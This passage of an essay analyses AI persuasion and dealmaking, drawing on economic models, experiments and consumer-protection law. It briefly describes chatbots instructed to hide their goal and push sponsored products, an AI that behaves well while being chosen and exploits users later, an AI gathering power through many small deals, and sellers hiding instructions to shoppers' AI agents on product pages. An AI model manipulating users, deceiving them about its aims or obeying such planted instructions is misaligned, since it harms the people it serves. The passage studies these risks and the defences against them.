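Defenders of the market-making view reply that the campaigns offer a trade many people don't want: effort today for better health in 30 years. A fad diet immediately gives people a sense of control and something to share with their friends. Lying also has drawbacks, because a liar loses credibility with people he will deal with again, and people already distrust strangers. Scammers get around this by posing as someone the victim trusts, such as the victim's bank.

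The persuasion experiments don't settle the question. In the political conversations, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so neither lying nor honesty had a clear advantage.

The reply about diets treats whatever people act on as being in their interest. That may predict behaviour well, but it has the awkward implication that the gym members who paid $70 a month and stayed at home also got a good deal, since they chose it. An AI that is very good at finding deals people will accept isn't necessarily good at finding deals that leave them better off, and an operator who earns money from each deal has more reason to look for the first kind.

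Another objection is that Johnson also flattered, badgered and threatened senators, which would have been unnecessary if good deals had been enough. One answer is that he couldn't reward or punish everyone over every vote, so senators could tell from his persistence which votes he really cared about. And since his post had little formal power, his ability to make threats must have come largely from the trading.

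This explains well how Johnson became powerful, but it doesn't show that every deal was good for the senator who accepted it. Once Johnson controlled the committee places, a senator who refused a deal risked losing a place he would otherwise have got by seniority. Accepting was better for him than refusing, but he could still end up worse off than if Johnson had never gained that control.

### Selling to a perfectly rational buyer

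*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that information alone can steer someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader wants. Its main example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge. The same example works for a seller and a buyer.

Suppose a product suits 30% of buyers. A buyer gains £10 if it suits her and loses £10 if it doesn't, and she can't tell in advance. Without more information she won't buy, because she would lose £4 on average. The seller can offer a test, but he must tell her how it works and what the result was.

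If the test is perfectly accurate, 30% of buyers pass and buy. The seller can do better with a test that passes every buyer the product suits and three in seven of those it doesn't. Out of 100 buyers, 30 of the first group pass and 30 of the second. A buyer who passes knows that her chance is now 50%, which is just enough to make buying worthwhile. (If she needs a little more encouragement, the seller can make the test slightly stricter.)

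| | Buyers who buy | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | £0 |
| Perfectly accurate test | 30% | £3 |
| Seller's preferred test | 60% | £0 |

The seller can't sell to more than 60% of buyers. If he let 40 unsuited buyers pass instead of 30, a pass would mean only a 43% chance that the product suited the buyer, and nobody would buy. In general, the largest share of buyers he can sell to is the buyer's initial confidence divided by the confidence she needs, here 0.3 / 0.5. A rational buyer is harder to steer when a mistake would cost her more. If a bad purchase would cost her £40 instead of £10, she would need to be 80% sure, and he could sell to at most 37.5% of buyers.

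She also can't end up worse off on average than she would be with no test, because she can always ignore it. But she is £3 worse off than she would be with full information, which counts as value extraction even though the seller told her nothing false. Half of the people who buy lose £10, which the average hides.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a car salesman might frankly tell some customers that a car isn't for them, because this makes the others more willing to buy. A chatbot that told four customers in ten not to buy would seem honest, and it would be, but it would still sell the product to twice as many people as the product suited.

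The seller's advantage shrinks if the buyer can check the product herself, because a buyer who is exactly 50% sure has a lot to gain from a little more information. If she could find out for £1 whether the product suits her, she would skip the check only if she was at least 90% sure. At 90%, the check costs as much as the expected loss it prevents. The seller's best response is a much stricter test, which sells to only a third of buyers. Buyers then gain £2.67 on average because they could check, even though they never pay to do so.

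### When buyers don't know what they aren't seeing

Real buyers rarely know exactly how a seller's test works, and the seller can often hide bad results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2025) models a seller who reports one public test but can then run others in secret and report only the good results. One of the paper's real examples is Merck, which delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

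If buyers are rational, this freedom can hurt the seller. They suspect he has hidden something, so they trust what he shows them less, and he would sometimes do better if he could promise not to run any more tests. The freedom matters when a lukewarm result would persuade a buyer to get the basic version and one more good result would persuade her to get the expensive one. It makes no difference in the simple sale above, because a buyer who passes the test already buys and one who fails it knows the product is wrong for her.

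A customer who doesn't think about the missing tests has no such protection. She treats the good results as if they were all the results, so the seller can leave her worse off on average than if she had never spoken to him.

### True facts, misleading story

A persuader can also mislead people without hiding anything. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), the listener already has all the facts, and the persuader only tells her how to interpret them.

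In their main example, an investor looks at an entrepreneur's five previous companies. The first two failed and the last three succeeded. If the investor starts with no idea of the entrepreneur's ability and counts all five companies equally, she should estimate a 57% chance that the next one succeeds. The entrepreneur tells her that he learned from his early failures, so only the last three count. That raises her estimate to 80%.

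Even if the first interpretation is true, the investor may find the second more convincing because it fits the record better. Two failures followed by three successes would occur 1.7% of the time if the chance of success were constant, and 8.3% of the time if it changed after the second company.

An honest adviser who gives her the correct interpretation may not help much. If she is willing to consider any interpretation that fits the record better than the true one, the entrepreneur can raise her estimate to 99%. The adviser could hold it down to 76%, but only by offering a false interpretation that fits the record better and happens to lead to the right estimate.

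A story can only change someone's beliefs so far. If the entrepreneur claimed that three successes in a row proved rare genius, the investor would have to believe that something very unlikely had happened, and she might prefer a more ordinary explanation. But giving her more facts doesn't necessarily protect her. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* describes simulations in which a longer record let the persuader inflate the listener's estimate further, because he had more stretches of good results to choose from.

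Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the real example of Jim Collins's management book *Good to Great*. Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had beaten the market for 15 years and described what they had in common. At the time, the story that these companies had changed for the better explained their share prices about eight times as well as the story that they hadn't. In the nearly two decades after publication, the companies did slightly worse than average, but the book was still a bestseller in 2016 and 2017.

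Private conversation makes this kind of persuasion easier. Suppose a broker is selling a fund that did well last year. Pat thinks only 20% of funds are good, and he will invest only if he believes at most 25% of bad funds do that well. Oscar thinks 40% of funds are good, but he has seen so many funds do well that he won't believe fewer than 40% of bad ones do. No single advert can persuade both of them. A broker who talks to them separately can tell each one a story he will accept, and a chatbot could do that with millions of customers.

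Finding the right story for each customer takes work. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) identifies computation as a key reason persuasive messages are hard to produce, so producing them will probably get easier as AI gets cheaper.

These results assume that people judge a story only by how well it fits what they know, without thinking up rival stories or asking why the persuader chose this one. An investor who asked why the entrepreneur's record should start with his third company would be harder to fool. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results still hold when people are somewhat sceptical of biased persuaders, but how often people ask such questions has to be measured.

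### Good for each person, bad for everyone

Honest deals that each leave both sides better off can still add up to something nobody wants. Johnson's committee swaps mainly affected the senators who made them, but when legislators trade votes, the resulting law also applies to people who had no part in the trade.

Riker and Brams (1973) show that vote trades can leave everyone worse off even when each trade benefits both legislators who make it. Suppose three legislators can trade votes in pairs. Each trade is worth £2 million to each trading legislator's district and costs the third district £5 million. If all three pairs trade, each district gains £4 million from its own two trades and loses £5 million from the third, so all three end up £1 million worse off. Yet backing out of one trade would cost a legislator's district another £2 million.

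Riker and Brams think that occasional vote trading is probably good for society but that systematic trading causes problems. An AI that made trades much easier to find could make vote trading systematic. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2021) reviews the later research and concludes that vote trading and vote markets are typically inefficient. Finding every possible trade between legislators would therefore not necessarily benefit the public.

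Honest information can also harm a group, even though it can't harm a rational individual on average. Suppose three towns vote on a stadium. One of them, chosen at random, will host it and gain £3 million, while the other two will each lose £2 million. Every town expects to lose about £0.3 million, so all three would vote no. The developer then truthfully names one town that won't host the stadium. Each of the other two now has an even chance of hosting it and expects to gain £0.5 million, so they both vote yes.

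The developer can do this wherever the stadium is going, so it always gets built, and before the announcement every town can expect to lose. A town can't protect itself the way a buyer can by ignoring the seller's test, because it can't make the other two towns ignore the announcement.

A powerful AI could offer deals that benefit each person who accepts but leave everyone worse off if they all accept. Suppose an AI offers ten million people a deal worth £50 to each of them. Each accepted deal also gives the AI a little more money, information or influence, and this extra power costs every one of the ten million a thousandth of a penny. If everyone accepts, each person gains £50 and loses £100. But someone who refuses gives up £50 to save a thousandth of a penny, so refusing makes sense only if millions of others refuse too.

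The argument depends on the £100 figure, which is invented. Banks and supermarkets also make millions of deals that suit their customers, and they have become powerful without leaving everyone worse off. The harm would have to come from what the AI or its operator did with the power. That harm would be greater if the power were hard to take back, as it was for senators who disliked Johnson but still needed his help.

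### Would competition between AIs prevent this?

If several AIs offered to arrange the same deal, they would have to accept a smaller share of the gains, as competing traders do. People could also use their own AI to compare the offers. But a dealmaker that serves more people can find more trades, which attracts more people. A small lead could therefore grow until one AI had most of the market, although this would happen more slowly if people could easily use several AIs at once.

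*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, a user talks to several AIs whose goals all differ somewhat from hers. Competition between them can serve her about as well as an AI that shared her goals exactly, as long as her goals are roughly a mixture of theirs.

Suppose a shopper wants a laptop and cares equally about price and battery life. One AI favours cheap laptops and another favours long battery life, so an even mixture of their interests matches hers. But if both AIs also earn commission whenever she buys something, every mixture of their interests favours her buying, even though she might do better to keep her old laptop. Adding more AIs that earn commission wouldn't fix this, because she would need one that gains from her not buying. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies the case of a single misaligned AI, where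 no competition protects the person it advises.

The hopeful result also applies to a user who tries several AIs and picks the best one. This case seems less safe in practice, because an AI can behave well while she is choosing and take advantage of her later, as the trained trustee did in the trust game.

Competition works differently when AIs offer interpretations. If one AI wants the investor to back the entrepreneur and another wants her to refuse, each has to tell a story that fits the record better than its rival's. The best-fitting stories make the record look inevitable, and a record that was bound to happen is no evidence of the entrepreneur's ability. Competition therefore keeps both AIs from steering the investor, but she also learns nothing from the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that she ends up back at her initial estimate of 50%, although the record justified 57%.

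They contrast this with a trial in which opposing lawyers compete by uncovering evidence and end up revealing all of it. Rival AIs would probably be most useful for questions that a fact can settle, such as what a fridge costs to run, and less useful for judging whether a fund manager is skilled or lucky.

Competition does even less about harm to other people. If several AIs compete to arrange vote trades, each legislator may keep more of the gain from each trade, but the harm to the district left out stays the same. Better terms would make legislators more willing to trade, so competition could make the joint result worse. Competition would help more if the danger were one AI becoming too powerful, because rival AIs would divide the power as long as they kept competing.

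## How much further could AI persuasion go?

Being able to refuse a deal or choose between rival AIs protects people only as long as they can still say no to a very persuasive system. Measurements already show that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in typed conversation, and later models may be even more so. The phrase "superhuman persuasion" has two meanings, which often confuses arguments about this.

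Suppose the best human salespeople sell something to 10 customers in 100, and an AI sells it to 15. Over a million conversations, the AI makes 50,000 more sales than they would. This is superhuman persuasion in a modest sense, and it could make a company rich or swing a close election. But 850,000 people still say no. A superhuman persuader in the strong sense could talk anyone into anything, including those people.

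### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

Some sceptics argue from history. If persuasion were like chess, where a few players beat everybody else, we would expect some people to win followers wherever they went. But most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and it is hard to name anyone who did it repeatedly in very different political systems.

One reply is that an AI wouldn't need a method that worked everywhere. It could back a hundred candidates and put its effort into the few who were doing well. That might give it a lot of political influence, but it wouldn't give it power over any particular voter.

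Sceptics similarly argue that, beyond a fairly low level of skill, a salesperson's results depend mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. The petition experiments partly support this, since AI won signatures mainly from people who already agreed with the cause, and its choice of strategy made fairly little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in getting people to act may be getting them to engage at all, rather than choosing the right technique. This counts against the strong sense of superhuman persuasion but not the modest one, because an AI can make very many attempts.

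Another argument is that social situations are too noisy for anyone to become extremely good at persuasion. A customer may refuse a good pitch because he slept badly, so a salesperson gets less reliable feedback than a chess player does. Suppose one pitch sells to 10% of customers and another to 11%. To tell them apart reliably, a seller would have to try each on about 15,000 people. That would take a salesperson who sees 20 customers a day about six years, but a chatbot with a million conversations a day could do it in under an hour. So noise limits human persuaders much more than it would limit a widely used AI, at least when the result of a pitch is known quickly. But the chatbot would learn only what works on average, and it could still fail to persuade the next customer.

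People also resist persuasion that they think is hostile. When one side of a campaign finds a message that works, the other side answers it. Customers become wary of tricks they have seen before. Cult leaders and con artists talk some people into ruinous decisions, but most of the people they approach walk away. This resistance is probably the best argument against the strong sense, although it applies less to an assistant that people trust.

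Finally, persuading others has presumably helped people survive and have children for a very long time, whereas algebra has not. If evolution has already refined human persuasion, it should be harder for AI to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics.

The debating experiments show why this argument is risky. The AI beat even the coached debaters by 4.1 points, apparently because it could supply more information than a person can type. Before the AI took part, humans might have seemed close to the ceiling because they differed so little from one another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that individuals in each group they tested typically differed from the group's average by only about 0.7 points. If evolution refined human persuasion, it did so only within the limits of human speech and memory.

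### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Some people expect AI to become much more persuasive because companies hold so much data about each of us. An AI that had read years of someone's messages might know which arguments had persuaded them before. It might build a simulation of that person, try thousands of arguments on it, and use only the best one in the real conversation. The adversaries in the computer games learned from simulated players in much the same way. How well this worked on a real person would depend on how accurate the simulation was, because a long search also finds arguments that work only because the simulation is wrong.

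An AI could also exploit inconsistent preferences. Someone torn between two job offers could probably be talked into either, and a persuader who understood why they were torn would know what to say. But the same person may have no doubts about keeping their savings. Inconsistency makes people easier to persuade about some choices and not others, so it isn't evidence that an AI could talk anyone into anything.

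A third argument is that an AI never gets tired or embarrassed. It can keep looking for what works, and a company could train it on actual sales instead of survey answers. This is a good reason to expect the modest lead to grow.

The most direct argument for the strong sense compares adults with children. *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay about the economy after AI becomes far more capable than people, gives the example of a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what she wants. Sometimes they use coercion or manipulation, but often they just point out consequences or let her try something new. The essay suggests that a much more capable AI might change adults' preferences just as easily.

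Critics reply that children also change what their parents do. Parents of young children sit through films they would never have chosen, and advertisers target children because children want things strongly and parents often can't talk them out of it. Parents may also have less influence than they hope over what their children are like as adults.

The comparison also combines two advantages. Parents know more than their child, but they also control her food, money and bedtime, and she can't leave. A clever babysitter has only the first advantage and may still fail to get her to eat her vegetables. There is some evidence that knowing less makes adults easier for an AI to persuade, but the difference is small. In the opinion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The gap between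 an adult and a future AI could be much wider. Even so, the parent comparison is most worrying for an AI that controls what people see and that they can't easily stop using.

### What size and training add

The largest study of what makes AI more persuasive is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested models that differed more than ten-thousandfold in the computing power used to train them. They also tried several ways to make a model of a given size more persuasive:

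| Change | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising reply, with openly available models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising reply, with companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

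The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the main training run, which teaches a model how to respond to users. This difference affected persuasiveness more than the researchers would expect from a hundred times more computing power. The 1.6-point estimate for size may not apply to the best commercial models. Among models that companies had finished training with their own methods, the estimate was only 0.3 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

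The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made little or no difference.

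The researchers think their judge could have done better if it had also chosen between different persuasion strategies. But the judge learned from changes of opinion, which may not reliably predict what people do. So a shop using the same method to sell phones would probably need to train its judge on sales.

The researchers estimate that combining the best model, instructions and training could have produced an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate. But lying on purpose didn't seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive.

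These gains support the claim in its modest sense much better than in its strong one. Suppose people's average agreement starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, and a model raises it by 10 points. Bringing everyone to complete agreement would take another 40. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, that means 25 tenfold increases, far more than anyone could build. The linear trend may not hold that far, but making models larger seems, on its own, a very slow way to make them irresistible.

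A change of format could help more. In the same project, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. So far, the evidence doesn't suggest that giving AI persuaders convincing faces and voices would add another large gain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages.

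### Does it help to know the person?

The small gain from personal information seems to conflict with earlier research. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that product adverts and political appeals ChatGPT had tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) also cites a claim that language models are more persuasive than humans when personalisation is optimised.

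The results may differ because Matz and colleagues tested short messages, whereas the 2025 project tested conversations. Someone writing an advert can't ask each reader what they care about, so knowing in advance should help. In a conversation, even a model that starts with no information can ask questions and respond to the answers. The corrected results of the GPT-4 debates are also consistent with a small effect of personalisation.

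The 2025 project tried three ways of using personal information, and none added more than one point. But the models had only the person's initial opinion, the reasons they gave for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. The project didn't examine what an AI could do with someone's bank statements and ten years of messages, so the argument that more personal data could make AI much more persuasive remains mostly untested.

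### Are newer models more persuasive?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In the first, in August 2025, conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and campaign adverts.

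This suggests that AI persuasion has improved, but it doesn't show by how much. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chat had seven turns and about 600 words from the AI, so some of the chat's lead over the video may come from the extra time and attention.

The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models and always had them argue against the person's existing view. Grok 4 was the only model in both experiments. Its average effect on the immigration question was 18.8 points in the first and 12.0 in the second. A change in experimental design can therefore change the result more than we would expect a new generation of models to, so comparing newer models in one study with older models in another is unreliable.

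In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest at 11.8. The best instructions also varied by model. Telling Claude to use information in its arguments seemed to help slightly, but giving GPT-5 the same instruction cut its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from that instruction, whereas the 2025 project had found one. A technique that makes one model more persuasive may make the next one less so, which makes it harder to predict progress by adding up past gains.

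### Why good arguments are hard to find

If an AI's advantage comes from searching for arguments, it matters how hard the search is. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Zachary Wojtowicz studies this mathematically. A persuader has a collection of true facts and must determine whether any selection of them would raise someone's belief in a claim above some threshold.

Suppose an estate agent wants a buyer to be at least 80% sure that a house is a good purchase. He could mention 30 facts. Each one settles some of her doubts but raises a smaller new one. Recent damp-proofing, for example, settles her worry about damp but suggests that the house used to be damp. He needs to settle all her big doubts without raising too many small ones.

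He can't just rank the facts and use the best ones, because the value of each fact depends on what else he says. Two of them may settle the same doubt, for example. With 30 facts there are about a billion possible selections, and every extra fact doubles that number. But if a colleague hands him a good selection, he can quickly check that it works.

Computer scientists call problems like this NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most experts think there isn't one. The paper's proof mistakenly treats sets with no member common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The conclusion still holds, because the estate agent's problem includes a known NP-complete problem called set cover. The task in set cover is to decide whether a small number of sets can together include everything on a list.

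The buyer's task is much easier than the agent's because she only has to judge whether the facts he chose support his claim, just as following a mathematical proof is easier than discovering one. Wojtowicz argues that this helps explain why people can be persuaded even when all the facts are public, since they may never have thought to combine those particular facts. It also means that a buyer can follow every step of the argument without noticing that a different selection of facts would have supported the opposite conclusion.

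The result suggests that more computing power may help an AI less than it seems. If the AI can find the best selection of facts only by trying every possible selection, a thousand times more computing power lets it handle just ten more facts. But this applies to the hardest cases, and many are easy. A seller with 100 independent customer reviews can quote the five best. He also only needs a selection good enough to make the sale.

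The result therefore concerns how hard it is to find a persuasive message, not how persuasive the best message could be. Human persuaders must miss many good combinations of facts, so a system that searches faster could do better than they do, which supports the modest sense. But for some buyers no selection of the facts reaches 80%, however much computing power is used to search. An honest persuader can't win those buyers over with facts alone, though it could still offer them a better price.

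### A test that would separate the two meanings

Most existing experiments measure how far the average person moves when they have little reason to resist. A better test of the strong sense would pay people to say no. Researchers could offer each participant a prize for refusing to sign a pointless form, then give an AI or an expert human an hour to change their mind. The persuader couldn't offer money or make threats. These invented results show what each view predicts:

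| Prize for refusing | Sign for an expert human | Sign for an AI with a modest lead | Sign for an AI that can talk anyone into anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 55% | 99% |
| £10 | 10% | 15% | 99% |
| £1,000 | 1% | 2% | 99% |

The modest AI already looks impressive when there is no prize, so researchers need the larger prizes to test whether people can resist it when they have a good reason to. They could also invite those who refused back for further sessions. If the share who eventually signed levelled off well below 100%, that would be evidence of a limit that persistence couldn't overcome.

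To measure progress, researchers would have to repeat the test on each new generation of models, using the same request, the same prizes and comparable participants. They would also need a reliable human comparison, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes a call to establish one before evaluating automated systems. The case for a low ceiling would look strong if a £10 prize was enough to make most people refuse each new generation, and much weaker if the prize had to rise to £100 and then £1,000.

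## What protects people, and how well does it work?

In ordinary life nobody pays people £1,000 to say no, so even a persuader with a modest advantage could take money from them. They have to rely on warnings, training, time to reconsider, the law, or an AI of their own. Most of these give some protection against mistakes in choosing or changed beliefs, but very little against deals that people have good reason to accept.

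### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing this protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to use facts and hide its goal. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

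| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference, probably because people could tell without it that they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

Showing people the instructions halved the effect. They argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative, though they weren't clearly angrier. The remaining effect of 6.3 points is still close to what professional canvassers achieved without any warning in the earlier opinion experiments, although those experiments used different policies and measured the effect differently.

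This may explain why "Sponsored" labels did so little in the book experiment. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels showed which books the shop was promoting without making clear that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. A more useful notice might read, "The shop has told this assistant to recommend some books over others." Nobody has tested a notice like that on people spending their own money.

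The protection may also fade as people get used to such notices. But it may be stronger for real customers, who could leave as soon as they saw the instructions, while participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages.

Disclosure protects people from having their beliefs changed, but only if the operator is honest about the AI's instructions. A fraudster won't be honest, and a legitimate company has a reason to be vague. People who saw the instructions thought less of the campaign's methods and supported tougher penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be compulsory and open to audit.

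### Fifteen minutes of training

Another approach is to teach people how chatbots become persuasive. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the replies that earn the highest reward. They also see how a model learns to use emotional appeals and personal details.

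The experiment had 274 American participants. Some took the tutorial and the rest watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to an AI that tried to get a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular reason, or recommended a featured hotel.

People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the AI wanted. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so the share of people who say yes falls by less than 42%. When the AI asked for money without a cause, 32.4% of the untrained group paid. If the tutorial had its average effect there, it would reduce that share to about 22% (plausible range 14% to just under 32%).

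The result is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and participants knew the payments weren't real. The researchers didn't test whether the effect lasts. They also don't know why the tutorial worked, since participants' higher ratings of their own AI knowledge didn't explain the effect.

Trained participants were also less likely to give to the charity, so the tutorial may make people resist good requests as well as bad ones. Fan and colleagues see some signs of better judgement because, among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 against $63) and less to the AI with no cause ($43 against $61). However, the money was imaginary and the groups were small.

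The hotel results are less encouraging. Trained participants rated the hotel AI as more truthful than untrained participants did, even though its most common techniques were biased information and claims of scarcity. Training in spotting manipulation should arguably have lowered that rating, but Fan and colleagues count the hotel AI as ethical and treat the higher rating as a good sign.

Like disclosure, this kind of training mainly protects against attempts to change people's beliefs. Knowing how a language model learns won't help anyone choose the right gym contract. The money-pump experiments suggest that people correct mistakes in their choices when the losses are quick and obvious, but the tutorial doesn't involve any losses.

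### Time to change your mind

EU law generally lets people cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The consumer organisation BEUC wants regulators to enforce this right for purchases inside games (*Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The 14 days give people time to notice a mistake or hear another view. The right does not stop deals that people find attractive, because they don't cancel them.

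A two-week cooling-off period may not be long enough for a persuasive effect to fade. Most of the AI's influence in the opinion experiments was gone after about ten months, but we can't tell from that follow-up how much was left after two weeks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite other experiments in which effects lasted for weeks. A cooling-off period may therefore help people most by giving them time to talk to a friend or compare prices.

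People also have to use the right to cancel for it to protect them. The gym's monthly members took more than two months to leave after their last visit. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney found a similar problem with online subscriptions. Cancellations jumped when a customer's payment card expired or was replaced, because the customer then had to act to stay subscribed. They estimate that customers' inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

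Suppose 100 people take out a subscription, 30 of them regret it, and 10 of those remember to cancel. A right to cancel helps only those 10. If the subscription ended unless the customer renewed it, all 30 would stop paying, though some happy customers would lose the service because they forgot to renew.

The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would apply a version of the second rule to free trials. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, a free trial could become a paid contract only after a reminder and the customer's express agreement. Online sellers would also have to provide a simple way to end a contract.

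A right to cancel does not help against a fraudster who disappears with the money, so a delay has to come before the payment to be useful. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours longer than usual.

Spending limits work against all three routes because they cap what a person can lose, whatever the reason for paying. Someone with a £200 limit can't send £20,000, even if they are convinced they should. A skilled fraudster will ask them to raise the limit, so the limit protects them best if raising it takes a day or needs a second person's approval.

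### Keeping the adviser apart from the seller

In the book experiment, the chatbot argued for sponsored books because the shop had told it to. If the company running a chatbot earned nothing from a sale, it would have no reason to give such instructions.

Banning paid recommendations has a precedent in financial advice. At the start of 2013, Britain banned investment firms from paying advisers commission on new sales. A 2014 review for the regulator found that sales fell for products that had paid high commissions and rose for those that had paid little or none. But customers then had to pay for the advice themselves, which isn't worthwhile for some people with small savings. A ban on paid recommendations by chatbots could likewise leave users having to pay, if commissions and adverts fund the free versions.

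In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. The next month, Anthropic said that Claude would carry no adverts. OpenAI's promise would rule out the most effective method in the book experiment, which was having the chatbot argue for a sponsor. But users can't easily check whether a company is keeping such a promise.

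The Digital Fairness Act would set rules for AI agents, which are systems that can act for a person, for instance by buying things. According to the law firm William Fry, an agent could buy without asking if its user had chosen that setting. But if the agent's provider was paid for proposing a deal, or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation.

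This gives providers a reason to charge a subscription instead of taking commission, because their agents could then work without interruption. The confirmation itself may protect people less, since someone the agent has already persuaded will probably click yes. In the book experiment, most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning which books were sponsored. The rule also leaves out financial services, where bad advice can cost the most.

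Separating the roles of adviser and seller stops a seller from using a trusted adviser to change people's beliefs or exploit their errors. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes by the adviser or good deals that give the operator more power.

### An AI that shops for you

An agent that works only for its user could prevent many mistaken choices. If it knew how often a gym member actually went, it could tell them to pay per visit. In the hotel example, it could add the likely minibar bill to the price of each room. If every guest had such an agent, hotels could no longer recover their losses on an £80 room, and the price would return to £100. Forgetful guests would save £20, while careful guests would lose the discount that forgetful guests had been paying for.

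*Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that consumer agents could also flag deceptive prices and negotiate for their users. Users wouldn't have to talk to the seller, so the seller would lose the chance to change their beliefs in conversation, but could still try to influence the agent.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how well this works in 113,472 trials with seven language models. They gave each model a choice between two closely matched products, such as headphones with the same price and rating. One came with an extra sentence saying, for instance, that it was a bestseller chosen by over 10,000 customers. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time.

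Six types of wording differed widely in how much more a seller could charge and still win half of the choices against an otherwise similar product, from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a seller could charge $121 instead of $100 for a pair of headphones. These differences barely showed at equal prices, where each type of wording won at least 95% of the choices.

Responding to a bestseller claim isn't necessarily a mistake, because a product's popularity can be evidence that it is good. But any seller can make the claim, and the models had no way to check it. They also accepted a much higher price for a product when told that nine in ten buyers keep it than when told that one in ten returns it, although the two statements give the same information.

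The models also tended to pick the first product listed, so the platform that orders the list has some influence even if its sellers write nothing misleading.

These results probably overstate the problem for a carefully designed agent. The instructions were short and neutral and didn't tell the model to be sceptical. The main reference model, GPT-4o, is also several generations old. The effects of the cues varied between models. Jev, a model built to output a choice directly instead of writing text, resisted most of them but still responded to the strongest bestseller claims.

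A seller who found a sentence that sways a popular model could use it on everyone who shops with that model. The seller could also test thousands of sentences by running the model, without waiting for customers. But the developer can run the same tests. Correcting a model is much easier than correcting people's habits, and one correction would protect all of the model's users.

Some sellers might hide instructions to a consumer's AI agent on a product page. William Fry notes that the proposed European ban on manipulative interfaces covers those that deceive consumers, but doesn't mention sellers that manipulate a consumer's agent.

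### When one side has the better agent

The user's agent may also have to bargain with a stronger one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without further help. In one market, every agent was based on Claude Opus 4.5, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. These agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned.

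Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus. For items that sold in more than one version, Opus agents got $2.68 more on average as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, or 13% and 12% of the average price of about $20. A Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

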